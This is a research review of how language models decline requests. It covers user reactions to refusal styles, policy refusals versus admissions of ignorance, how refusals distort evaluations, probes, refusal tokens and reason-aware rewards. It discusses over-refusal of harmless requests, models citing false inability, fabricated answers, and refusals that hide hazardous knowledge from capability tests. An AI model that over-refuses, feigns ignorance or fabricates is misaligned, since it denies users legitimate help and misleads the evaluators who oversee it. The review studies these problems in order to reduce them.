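Refusals did little harm to people's overall view of the system. After the 18 questions, participants rated it on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, competent and useful. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher on average, a difference well within chance. The gap was 0.41 points among people with a strong need for closure (a dislike of uncertainty and open questions). These participants also rated correct answers and fabrications more alike, so they may be among the users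 who most need a system that abstains, even though they object to abstention most.

### Giving a reason and giving partial help

Refusals often pair an explanation with an offer of something else, so it is hard to tell which of the two users appreciate. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024), an early study, compared four styles of refusal: brief, factual, diverting and opinionated. Participants found brief refusals with no reason the most frustrating and least useful, and they generally liked the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else.

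Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, allow a closer comparison. They had 480 people rate eight replies each, for 3,840 ratings in all. Each participant played a user with a harmless or a malicious purpose and asked questions that looked innocent by themselves, such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone. Four of the eight replies answered in full. The other four each used a different style:

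- **Direct refusal** declined and gave no reason.
- **Explained refusal** declined and said why.
- **Redirection** declined and offered related information.
- **Partial help** gave general information but left out the specifics, and didn't mention that it was holding anything back.

The table shows how far each style scored from a full answer on seven-point scales. For frustration, a higher number is worse.

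| | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial help | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Compared with a direct refusal, explaining the refusal raised satisfaction by 0.77 points and perceived transparency by 1.53. Partial help raised satisfaction by 2.04 points. The effect of an explanation on satisfaction was about the same whether participants played a harmless user (0.78) or a malicious one (0.74).

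The 2.04 points can't all be attributed to the help, because partial help also left out the refusal. Users may have liked getting some information, or they may not have noticed that anything was missing. Redirection also gave related information but stated the refusal, and it raised satisfaction by only 0.71 points. The study didn't test partial help that stated what it had left out, which would show how much of the advantage depends on hiding the refusal.

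Participants rated partial help slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although the system told them it was withholding something only in the explained refusal. Designers therefore can't rely on user ratings to establish that a reply is honest about what it leaves out.

### What current models say when they refuse

The refusals in these experiments differ from those current models write. Most of the policy refusals Li and colleagues collected condemn the request as harmful or wrong. About 90 percent state the refusal outright, and none of the 16 models softened it with a hedge. In the OpenAI and Anthropic models studied, the share of refusals containing an apology fell from over 90 percent in models from early 2024 to between 0 and 4 percent by early 2026.

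Models offered to help with something else in 55 percent of refusals and supplied a safer alternative in 39 percent. Many current refusals therefore combine a reason, a moral judgement and an alternative, whereas Zheng and colleagues' refusal styles mostly kept these separate. The moral judgement may reduce the benefit of giving a reason. About 40 percent of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm expressed disapproval, which could add to the shame of someone already in distress.

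Li and colleagues didn't measure how users reacted, so their study doesn't confirm this concern. Their prompts were all harmful, so the results also don't show how the same models word their replies when they decline from ignorance.

### Whether it matters which reason users hear

None of these experiments compares declining a request out of ignorance with declining the same request because of policy. Nahar and colleagues used only missing or conflicting information, while Zheng and colleagues used only requests that raised safety concerns. Wester and colleagues covered both technical limits and policy restrictions, but in two separate studies.

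*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It analyses 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' replies to their request and vote for the better one. A classifier sorted the replies into ordinary answers, "ethical" refusals and "technical" refusals, which cite missing information or abilities. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 percent and ethical refusals 8 percent. Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13 percent of the time and ethical refusals 4 percent.

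Pasch suggests that users may resent a moral judgement more than an admission of limits, but the two kinds of refusal also answered different requests. A typical technical refusal concerned something such as the current price of gold, which a model can't provide without live data. OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged 70 percent of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, so many of these were probably over-refusals. Ethical refusals won 11 percent of the time on flagged prompts and 7 percent on the rest. Even the higher figure is below the 16 percent for technical refusals, but this comparison still involves different requests.

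A non-exhaustive search of the literature found no experiment that varies the stated reason for a refusal while keeping the request fixed, or that later reveals the stated reason to be false. Such an experiment would need requests for which ignorance and policy are both believable reasons to decline, such as ffrench-Constant and colleagues' request for the fifth word of a Harry Potter chapter.

Researchers could randomly assign each participant one of three replies, then one of two discoveries about the assistant:

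| The assistant's reply | Discovery: it had the answer, but a rule forbade giving it | Discovery: it lacked the answer, and no rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | The reason was false | The reason was true |
| "I'm not allowed to share that." | The reason was true | The reason was false |
| "I can't answer that." | No clear reason | No clear reason |

Before the discovery, the researchers would record participants' satisfaction and whether they looked elsewhere, rephrased the question or gave up. Afterwards, participants would answer further questions with the assistant's help and earn money for correct answers, so their reliance on it would measure trust better than a rating does.

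The bottom row matters because people might trust an assistant less simply on learning that it had withheld an answer. To isolate the effect of feigned ignorance, the researchers would take the difference in reliance between the two discoveries in the top row and subtract the same difference in the bottom row. This comparison would need about 350 people per group, or 2,100 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

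### What ratings would teach a model

Because users dislike refusals, preference training can teach a model to avoid them. Tests that give credit only for right answers already encourage guessing, since a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention. Satisfaction ratings could encourage it more, because they rank a wrong answer above an abstention.

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering correctly, and its reward is the average satisfaction in Nahar and colleagues' group with two explained refusals. A guess then earns

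3.77p + 2.99(1 − p),

while an explained refusal earns 1.91. The guess earns more at every value of p, including zero. To make the model decline whenever it was less than 50 percent sure, a developer would have to deduct about 2.9 points for each wrong answer, which is nearly three quarters of the scale's whole range.

This calculation assumes that the people who supply preference data rate answers as the participants did, without being able to check them. Developers can ask raters to verify facts, or use automatic checks. The participants also never compared a fabrication with a refusal of the same question, as raters usually do for preference training. Pasch's data consist of such comparisons, and refusals did badly there too, but nobody recorded whether the preferred answers were correct.

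Evidence also suggests that training doesn't simply follow users' tastes. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, programs that score replies during training or evaluation. These often ranked partial help lowest, although users preferred it to every kind of refusal, and several gave direct refusals their top score when the user's purpose was malicious. On declining from ignorance, Muhamed and colleagues found that OLMo-2 models made more correct refusals after preference training. Developers can therefore use their choice of raters and instructions to counter the risk that ratings will favour fabrication.

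Chatbot Arena votes suggest that users penalise policy refusals more than admissions of inability. If so, training on those votes might also reward a model for claiming inability when its real reason is a policy. Nobody seems to have tested this. Models rarely claim inability when they refuse openly harmful requests, so it doesn't appear to have happened there. The risk is probably greater on borderline requests, where users are more likely to object to a rule and a claim of ignorance is easier to believe.

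## What evaluators can and cannot learn from a refusal

Evaluators, like users, often can't tell from a reply whether a model declined out of ignorance or on policy grounds. They still have to decide how to count each declined question, whether they are testing the model's knowledge or how well it follows its rules.

### The range of hidden knowledge

If a model answers a share c of the questions correctly and declines a share d, the share it could have answered correctly lies between c and c + d. More exactly, it is

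c + q × d,

where q is the share of the declined questions that the model would have got right if it had tried. The refusals themselves don't reveal q.

If a model correctly answers 10 of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens and declines the other 90, it may know the answers to only those 10, to all 100, or to any number in between. A capability test that counts refusals as failures would score it at 10 percent, below the 25 percent expected from blind guessing on four-option questions. If the model knows nearly all the answers it declined to give, that score badly understates its knowledge, and anyone who fine-tunes the refusals away can get them.

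The same replies might score 90 percent on a safety test, because 90 of them contained nothing dangerous. But if most of those 90 truthfully admitted ignorance, the score overstates the protection the policy provides. The policy may have had no effect on those replies, and a later model with the same policy and more knowledge might answer the questions this one couldn't.

Even the ends of the range are approximate. The lower end includes lucky guesses as knowledge. The upper end is accurate only if a model doesn't know the answers to the questions it gets wrong, but Goel and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose wrong options while still representing the right ones.

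The range can also be wide on harmless questions. For Llama-3.1-405B, which declined more than half of the *HalluLens* questions, the range is 32 to 88 percent.

The wording of a test also affects d. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option sharply increased abstention in every model tested. Without the option, the models answered most of the same questions correctly. Some of those answers were probably guesses, since a guess is right half the time with only two options. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "Unknown" as proof of ignorance.

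### How reliable the labels are

A tester also has to decide which replies count as declining. Keyword rules take the least effort, but Du and Hu found that they miss replies that point out a false premise without apologising. They can also wrongly count an apology followed by an answer. They are even worse at identifying why a model declined. Wen and colleagues list five ways of expressing abstention and separate "cannot assist" from a lack of knowledge, but a phrase such as "I can't help with that" could belong to either type.

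Many recent studies use a language model as the judge. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for AbstentionBench, and it agreed with human labels on 88 percent of a sample of replies. Errors at this rate matter when declining is uncommon. If a model declines 20 of 100 questions and the judge is right 88 percent of the time on both kinds of reply, it will label about 27 replies as refusals, of which roughly 10 are answers. GPT-5.5 did better, matching human labels of the stated reason about 94 percent of the time, while the small model in Zahraei and colleagues' study did worse and often counted answers as refusals.

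Human labels are also an imperfect standard for the reasons behind refusals. Von Recum and colleagues' labellers rarely all agreed, and a judge checked against such labels can hardly be more reliable than they are.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

AbstentionBench avoids part of the problem by leaving out policy refusals and using questions that a model should not answer definitively. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets and mainly measured recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, even if it didn't include the words "I don't know".

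Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made almost no difference to how well Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on average.

Training models to reason in writing made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24 percent less on average than the chat models they were built from. The decline extended to mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The researchers had made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing numbers and solved the problem anyway.

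When the model s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its answers became more accurate, but it got no better at abstaining on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. A tester who reads only the final answer would miss this evidence that the model had noticed a problem. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may differ in size for current ones.

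In Tülu 3, a series of models with published versions from each training stage, fine-tuning on examples and preference training mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, reduced it. A similar last stage nearly doubled OLMo-3-32B's refusals of sensitive survey questions, according to Zahraei and colleagues. The models and questions differ, but together these results suggest that the same kind of training could make a model admit ignorance less often and refuse sensitive questions more often. A test that combined both in one refusal rate might show no change.

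### Asking the model for the source of its uncertainty

A tester can also ask the model why it is declining. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* with UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions. Each of 18 models had to answer, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or lacked information, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question was sound but beyond the model's abilities.

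The researchers knew in advance which questions were flawed. For the model's own limits there can be no fixed list, so they used whichever answerable questions that model failed to answer correctly. They then calculated an F1 score for each label, which combines recall with precision (how often the label is right when the model uses it). For "Model Uncertain",

recall R = share of failed answerable questions that get the label,

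precision P = R ÷ (R + share of flawed questions that get the label),

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

A model that gives the label to 30 percent of the questions it fails and to 10 percent of the flawed ones has a precision of 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 and an F1 of 0.43, reported as 43.

The table shows results for some of the models. The knowledge questions normally require a web search, which the models didn't have.

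| | Knowledge: flawed question | Knowledge: own limits | Mathematics: flawed question | Mathematics: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, thinking | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-235B's score for recognising its own limits in mathematics fell from 84.8 to 0.0 in the thinking version, while its accuracy rose only from 78.9 to 80.0 percent. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads a model to expect a solution to exist, so it attributes its failures to the question. They found such cases by hand. For example, models that didn't know which joke an editor had removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day often called the question vague or unverifiable, even though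 it was well defined.

But the score alone can't establish that explanation, because a model also gets a low score for its own limits if it never declines and gives wrong answers. That is fabrication, not a mistaken reason for declining. The effect also isn't universal, since GPT-5 mini reasons before answering and had the highest score in that column.

When models were asked to give a reason for declining, their accuracy was about the same as when they could give only a generic "I don't know". In the two models examined more closely, the overall rate of declining was also about the same. The fixed labels made the replies easy to sort, and a hand check of 100 outputs found that the program had read every label correctly. The check did not show whether the models' stated reasons were true.

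UA-Bench has no label for declining on policy grounds. A tester could easily add one, but would have no answer key for why a model declined a hazardous question. Checking a model that wrote "Policy" would require knowing whether it could have answered, which is what the tester was trying to find out.

### What a guessing rate counts

The firm Artificial Analysis regularly publishes figures on how often current models guess. They come from a test described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, which poses difficult factual questions in law, health, business, software and other fields. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main measure of guessing is

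hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines 15, its rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 50 percent, although only 20 percent of its replies were wrong.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also from Artificial Analysis, gave 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort.

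These differences don't show which model knows most. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Combining the net score with the hallucination rate gives approximate shares for each model:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Possible range of knowledge |
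|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59% to 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 65% to 83% |

Claude gave more correct answers, but the ranges overlap so much that Gemini could know more and withhold answers more often. The true figures are probably well below the upper ends of the ranges, because the models were told to decline when they didn't know the answer.

A developer can also change the rate without changing the model's knowledge much. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The rise to 59 percent in GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret, because the firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

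The measure doesn't separate reasons for declining. Under the grading instructions, refusals, empty replies, admissions of ignorance and requests for more context all count as "not attempted". In one of the examples given to the grader, a model writes that it doesn't know who proposed a famous thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply counts as not attempted even though Ginet is correct.

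A policy refusal lowers the hallucination rate as much as an admission of ignorance does, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Most of the questions behind the published rates are ordinary professional ones, so policy refusals are probably rare and the rates mainly reflect guessing. If the same formula were applied to questions about pathogens, a model with a strict refusal policy would appear to be good at recognizing what it doesn't know.

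### Testing capability behind the refusals

On general tests, evaluators can usually treat refusals as a nuisance. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes up to 30 retries when a request to a model fails, followed by a manual review. The model may lose points if every available service blocks a question, but the firm considers this effect immaterial. In one of the firm's tests of office work, a model can use a special command to abandon an impossible task and give a reason, such as missing files. This lets evaluators distinguish giving up from failing, although the instructions don't mention policy as a possible reason.

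Safeguards outside the model can also affect a score. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) labelled its result "with fallback". Such a score describes the product that customers use, but it may understate the stronger model's ability. The range from c to c + d doesn't account for this, because a wrong answer from the weaker model doesn't look like a refusal.

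To learn what a model could do without its policy, a developer can test a version trained not to refuse. If that version answered all 100 of the pathogen questions and got 40 right, the tester could correct for guessing. With four options, and with k as the share of questions whose answers the model knows,

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4,

so a score of 0.40 means that k is 0.20. The range of 10 to 100 would shrink to an estimate of about 20, and most of the 90 refusals would turn out to have hidden nothing.

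This estimate assumes that the extra training left the model's knowledge intact. Fine-tuning can lower scores for unrelated reasons. For example, Son and colleagues' knowledge training lowered Llama-3-8B's scores in school mathematics. A tester can check for this by giving both versions of the model harmless questions of similar difficulty. If their scores match, the gap on hazardous questions probably comes from policy refusals.

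A tester with an open model can instead remove the refusal direction. When Aaliyan did this to Llama-3.1-8B, most policy refusals disappeared while epistemic abstention hardly changed. If the same held for hazardous questions, most of the remaining refusals would be admissions of ignorance. But stronger interventions can make a model fabricate answers when it doesn't know, so the tester would have to check the new answers, not just count them.

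Someone with access only to the public product can do neither. The honest course is to publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers separately, with the range of scores they imply, instead of a single score.

### Whether probes could tell the reasons apart

Probes might identify the reason for a refusal without a second version of the model. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested part of this idea on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. For each question, Wagner recorded the model's confidence, based on the probability of the words in its answer, and the score of a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether the question was answerable. The table gives the averages for Gemma 2 2B on a standardised scale.

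| | Answered correctly | Answerable, but answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence separated right answers from the rest but barely distinguished the model's own failures from unanswerable questions. The probe did the opposite, so the two signals together could indicate whether a model lacks an answer or the question has none. Across the five models, the probe's AUC for answerability was 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for a classifier that used only confidence.

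Much of that success came from wording. A classifier that used only the words of the questions, and no model, reached 0.87 because the two groups of questions came from different sources. Wagner then used real questions from an online forum, some of which rested on a false premise. The word-only classifier fell to 0.59 and the trained probes fell to 0.69–0.73. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored 0.67 at best. The activations therefore hold extra information, but far less than the first result suggests.

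Wagner set separate cut-offs for confidence and answerability with the 8-billion-parameter model. This kept both kinds of error within preset limits while the model still gave 75 percent of the correct answers, compared with 31 percent under a single confidence cut-off. Merging the signals into one learned score raised the figure to 81 percent, but a tester could no longer tell which signal had caused the model to decline.

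Neither signal concerns policy, so a tester would need a third signal for harmfulness. This may be possible, since Itai and colleagues found that activations in the middle layers clearly separated real from invented subjects, and harmful from harmless actions. But they used fixed templates and two small models, so the separation may not appear in ordinary requests. Son and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of declined request, but it did only modestly better than one trained on shuffled labels.

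Even an accurate probe would describe the request, and not necessarily why the model refused it. When both reasons apply, both signals should be present, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless. To establish the cause, a tester would have to change one signal and see whether the model still declined.

A probe for correctness may be more useful because it could help estimate q, the share of refusals that hide an answer. Wagner trained probes to predict, before a model replied, whether it would answer correctly. Their AUC was about 0.6 in the two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 in the three larger ones. A tester could train such a probe on harmless questions and apply it to the questions a model refused. However, hazardous questions may look different inside the model, and the probe may then respond to the danger rather than to what the model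 knows. The tester could check for this directly by comparing the probe's predictions with the answers of a version of the model trained not to refuse.

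## Training models to mark why they decline

An evaluator who wants to know why a model declined has to infer the reason from an ambiguous reply. A developer can try to avoid this problem by training the model to label its reason when it declines, or by rewarding it for giving the correct reason.

### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues published the simplest version of this idea in 2024, under the name refusal tokens. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the method adds a few new ones that serve as markers:

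1. Sort the training requests by whether the model should decline and, if so, for which reason.
2. Put a marker at the start of every sample reply. One marker introduces ordinary answers, and each reason for declining has a marker of its own.
3. Fine-tune the model on these replies. It learns to choose a marker first and then to write a reply that fits.
4. When someone uses the model, read the probability of each marker before the reply begins. If a marker's probability is above the threshold for that reason, insert the marker and let the model continue from it. Otherwise, insert the marker for an ordinary answer.

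The five reasons were safety, incomplete requests, indeterminate questions, unsupported tasks and requests that treat the model as human. The main result was that a developer could raise or lower the refusal rate of one finished model by changing the thresholds. Without markers, the developer would have to train several models on different proportions of refusals.

Suppose a developer starts with a threshold of 0.5 for every reason, then finds that the model refuses too many harmless requests and invents too many answers. The developer raises the safety threshold to 0.8 and lowers the threshold for incomplete requests, which include questions with a false premise, to 0.2. If two markers pass their thresholds, the more probable one wins. With invented probabilities, four requests might turn out like this:

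| Request | Safety marker | Incomplete marker | Result at 0.5 and 0.5 | Result at 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a stuck process? | 0.60 | 0.02 | Declines: safety | Answers |
| Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? | 0.01 | 0.35 | Answers | Declines: incomplete |
| How do I break into this filing cabinet to steal documents? | 0.95 | 0.01 | Declines: safety | Declines: safety |
| What is this private person's phone number? | 0.55 | 0.30 | Declines: safety | Declines: incomplete |

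The first two rows show the intended benefit. But the changes would also make the model answer a harmful request whose safety probability is 0.7, and decline a question about a real but obscure novel if the incomplete marker's probability reached 0.25.

The last row shows a less obvious problem. The stated reason has switched from a rule to missing information, even though the request and the model are the same. Both reasons apply to this request, but a single marker can express only one, so the reason the user is given depends on the thresholds.

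In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) built on the refusal-token method. They fine-tuned a model with a marker for each category, used the model's activations to compute a direction for each category, and steered along those directions instead of adjusting thresholds. During use, a small probe determines whether to steer towards or away from refusal. This reduced over-refusal of harmless prompts and increased refusal of harmful ones, and the same intervention worked on other models with the same architecture without more training. These results concern policy refusal and don't show whether the model became better at declining from ignorance.

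### Labelled reasons from CoCoNot

The five reasons come from CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman and colleagues (2024) built for *The Art of Saying No*. It has more than 11,000 training requests that a model should not simply fulfil, each with a suitable reply, and about 900 similar-looking requests that it should. Joad and colleagues used the same categories to look for separate refusal directions. The categories only partly match the division between epistemic abstention and policy refusal:

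| CoCoNot category | What it covers | Closest kind of declining |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | False premises, missing details, unintelligible requests | Epistemic abstention, though the fault is in the question |
| Indeterminate | Things nobody knows, matters of opinion | Epistemic abstention for the unknown; neither kind for opinions |
| Unsupported | Images or sound, very long outputs, events after training | Closer to epistemic abstention |
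| Humanizing | Questions about the model's feelings or personal life | Neither kind |
| Safety | Dangerous topics, offensive language, privacy, copyright | Policy refusal |

CoCoNot's biggest gap is that it has no category for ordinary ignorance, where a fact is well documented but the model never learned it, such as a minor tennis player's birthplace. CoCoNot's labels depend only on the request, whereas a label for ordinary ignorance has to come from the model's own attempts to answer, as in R-Tuning and CRaFT. Von Recum and colleagues have a category for information that was available before training but absent from the training data, though a person reading a refusal can rarely tell whether it belongs there.

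A developer who trains on CoCoNot alone would get a model that can mark policy refusals and several kinds of flawed questions, but not questions it doesn't know the answer to. Adding a sixth category based on the model's own wrong answers would be fairly easy, but those labels would go out of date during training. CRaFT tries to reduce this problem.

Brahman and colleagues found that direct fine-tuning on this kind of data could make models refuse too often and weaken their general ability, and that training only a small add-on struck a better balance. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026), a later paper on abstention, argues that gains from this kind of training often don't carry over to requests unlike the training examples.

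### A marker copies its labels

The model learns to predict which marker the training data would attach to a request. The markers in that data record what a person or another model thought the reason should be, so the model's prediction isn't a reading of its internal state. The prediction could be right while the refusal has a different cause. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a stuck process because of the word "kill", and then mark the refusal as a safety matter because the training data put that marker on most requests containing the word.

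The labels also lose information. When a refusal gives more than one reason, the labelling rules that Li and colleagues wrote for GPT-5.5 keep only the reason closest to the phrase that declines. This makes the labels consistent, but "I can't share her number, which I don't have, for privacy reasons" would be labelled as a lack of information only because of its word order.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured how far steering can change a model's stated reason for declining without changing its decision. They gave Gemma-2-9B ten requests to reveal its instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?", which it normally declined or deflected by talking about itself as an AI. They then steered the model by adding the average difference between its activations on harmful and ordinary requests. It still declined in more than 80 percent of cases,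 but its explanations changed. When asked for the full text of its safety guidelines, it now said it couldn't provide information "that could be used to harm others".

The researchers counted words and phrases associated with dangerous content. The rate rose from 2.6 per 100 tokens to 7.1 when the push was as large as the usual difference between harmful and ordinary requests, and to 10.4 when it was twice as large. Random pushes of the same size produced rates of 1.1 to 2.2. The count included "I cannot provide", which doesn't refer to any danger, so the figures somewhat overstate how often the model cited harm. The reverse experiment, which pushed harmful requests towards talk about being an AI, had a much smaller effect.

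This evidence comes from only ten prompts and concerns the wording of refusals rather than trained markers. But if a model can keep declining while its explanation changes this much, a marker could match the explanation that follows it and still be weak evidence of what caused the refusal. That would also fit the proposal by Son and colleagues that a model first commits to declining and only later specifies a reason.

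### Refusal statements and rationales

A developer can also make a model's reason for declining visible by changing the sample refusals it is trained on. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four pretrained models on the same requests, paired with stock refusal statements, rationales (the reasons for refusing), or both. Rationales alone had an advantage that persisted as the amount of safety data grew. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

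| Safety examples | Harmless XSTest prompts answered: statement | rationale | both | Harmful requests fulfilled: statement | rationale | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48 | 71 | 39 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 512 | 32 | 75 | 37 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 71 | 36 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 70 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The harmful requests are from MaliciousInstruct, the test set on which rationales did worst. When the safety data contained statements alone, adding more of it made the model refuse many more harmless prompts, and by 2,048 examples it answered only about one in six. With rationales alone, it kept answering about seven in ten. Rationales had the same advantage in the other three models at every dataset size, and in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters trained on 256 examples.

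The rationale versions were sometimes slightly less safe than the versions trained on both parts. With 512 examples, the rationale versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B fulfilled 12 and 11 percent of the MaliciousInstruct requests, compared with 3 and 6 percent for the versions trained on both parts. With 2,048 examples, the difference was at most 2 percentage points. On four sets of prompts designed to trick a model into complying, the rationale versions did about as well as those trained on both parts, and usually better than those trained on statements. General ability showed no clear pattern. Llama's MMLU score was 6 points lower with rationales than with both parts, while Mistral's was 4 points higher.

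Naming the action in the rationale helped further. With 256 examples, Llama answered 80 percent of the harmless prompts after training on rationales such as "counterfeiting money is illegal", but 66 percent when the rationale was only that "this kind of behavior" was illegal. A specific reason seems to teach the model more about what distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, and it also gives the user more information.

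Stock statements cause problems partly because they are fixed. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered fell from 71 to 44 percent, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. With 15 different refusal statements instead of the usual ones, Llama answered 55 percent. The researchers suggest that a repeated opening makes the model more likely to associate a whole type of reply with superficial features of the request.

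A refusal token is about as fixed an opening as one could design, so training with these markers might strengthen the link between a risky-sounding word and a refusal. Jain and colleagues' method has two safeguards that this experiment lacked. Ordinary answers also carry a marker, and a developer can raise the threshold after training. Testing whether these safeguards are enough would require directly comparing markers with rationales, which neither study does.

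In one of Kim and Kim's examples, safety training led a model to give the wrong kind of reason for declining. Asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, a model trained on both parts replied that, as an AI language model, it had no "physical capabilities to fix pipes or cracks", and recommended a plumber. The version trained on rationales explained how to use epoxy putty. The first reply is true but irrelevant, because the user wanted instructions, not a repair. The model cited inability, but it more likely declined because its refusal training had spread to a harmless request.

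Training on rationales is less suitable when the decision should be explicit, because the replies often condemn the request without saying that the assistant is declining it. The study covers only safety, and nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for epistemic abstention, which would train a model on replies that explain what it is missing without opening with "I don't know".

### Grading the reason

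To reward a model for giving the right reason when it declines, a developer needs a way to grade the reason. Some recent evaluations already record the reason separately from the decision. The biology benchmark *RefusalBench* classifies each reply by how far the model complied and by reason, using 16 categories. One category is a claim that the model cannot do the task when the real question is whether it should.

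Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, did something similar for models that answer questions about images. The images didn't contain the answers to their questions. A language model classified each reply as an attempted answer, a refusal for lack of evidence, a refusal on safety grounds or a refusal with no clear reason. It also flagged replies that mixed refusal wording with an attempted answer. Because the questions were all harmless, any refusal on safety grounds gave the wrong reason, even though declining was correct.

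The researchers then varied the instructions. Telling the models to refuse if the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. Telling them to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally changed little in two of the three models, but it raised refusals by 10 to 13 points in the smallest, InternVL3-2B, when it should have had no effect. A grader that counted only correct decisions would have scored that increase as an improvement. Fine-tuning and preference training increased refusals more than instructions did, but they also produced replies that declined and then attempted an answer.

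### Paying for the right explanation

Liang and colleagues went further and made the reason part of the reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on questions that are clearly worded but have no answer, such as a mathematics problem that asks for *x*² + *y* and never defines *y*. The reward depends on the question:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know", wrong reason | "I don't know", right reason |
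|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question has an answer | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Question has no answer | – | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

A second, small language model decides whether the stated reason matches a reference explanation. (Replies in the required format earn another point in every case.)

The extra 0.7 changes when declining pays. Let *u* be the probability that a question has no answer, *v* the chance that the model would give the right reason, and *p* its chance of answering correctly if there is an answer. Declining is better on average when

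*u*(0.3 + 0.7*v*) − (1 − *u*) > (1 − *u*)*p*.

If *p* is 0.6, a model that can always identify the flaw should decline once *u* passes 0.62, while one that never can should wait until *u* passes 0.84. The reward therefore favours declining when the model can identify the flaw and discourages declining on vague suspicion.

On test questions from the same kinds of source as the training data, the trained model abstained on 68 percent of the unanswerable ones, up from 9 percent before training, and also gave the right reason on 55 percent, up from under 1 percent. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, abstained on 58 percent and also gave the right reason on 50 percent. The trained model correctly answered 57 percent of the answerable questions, up from 49 percent, and wrongly declined 20 percent of them, up from 19 percent.

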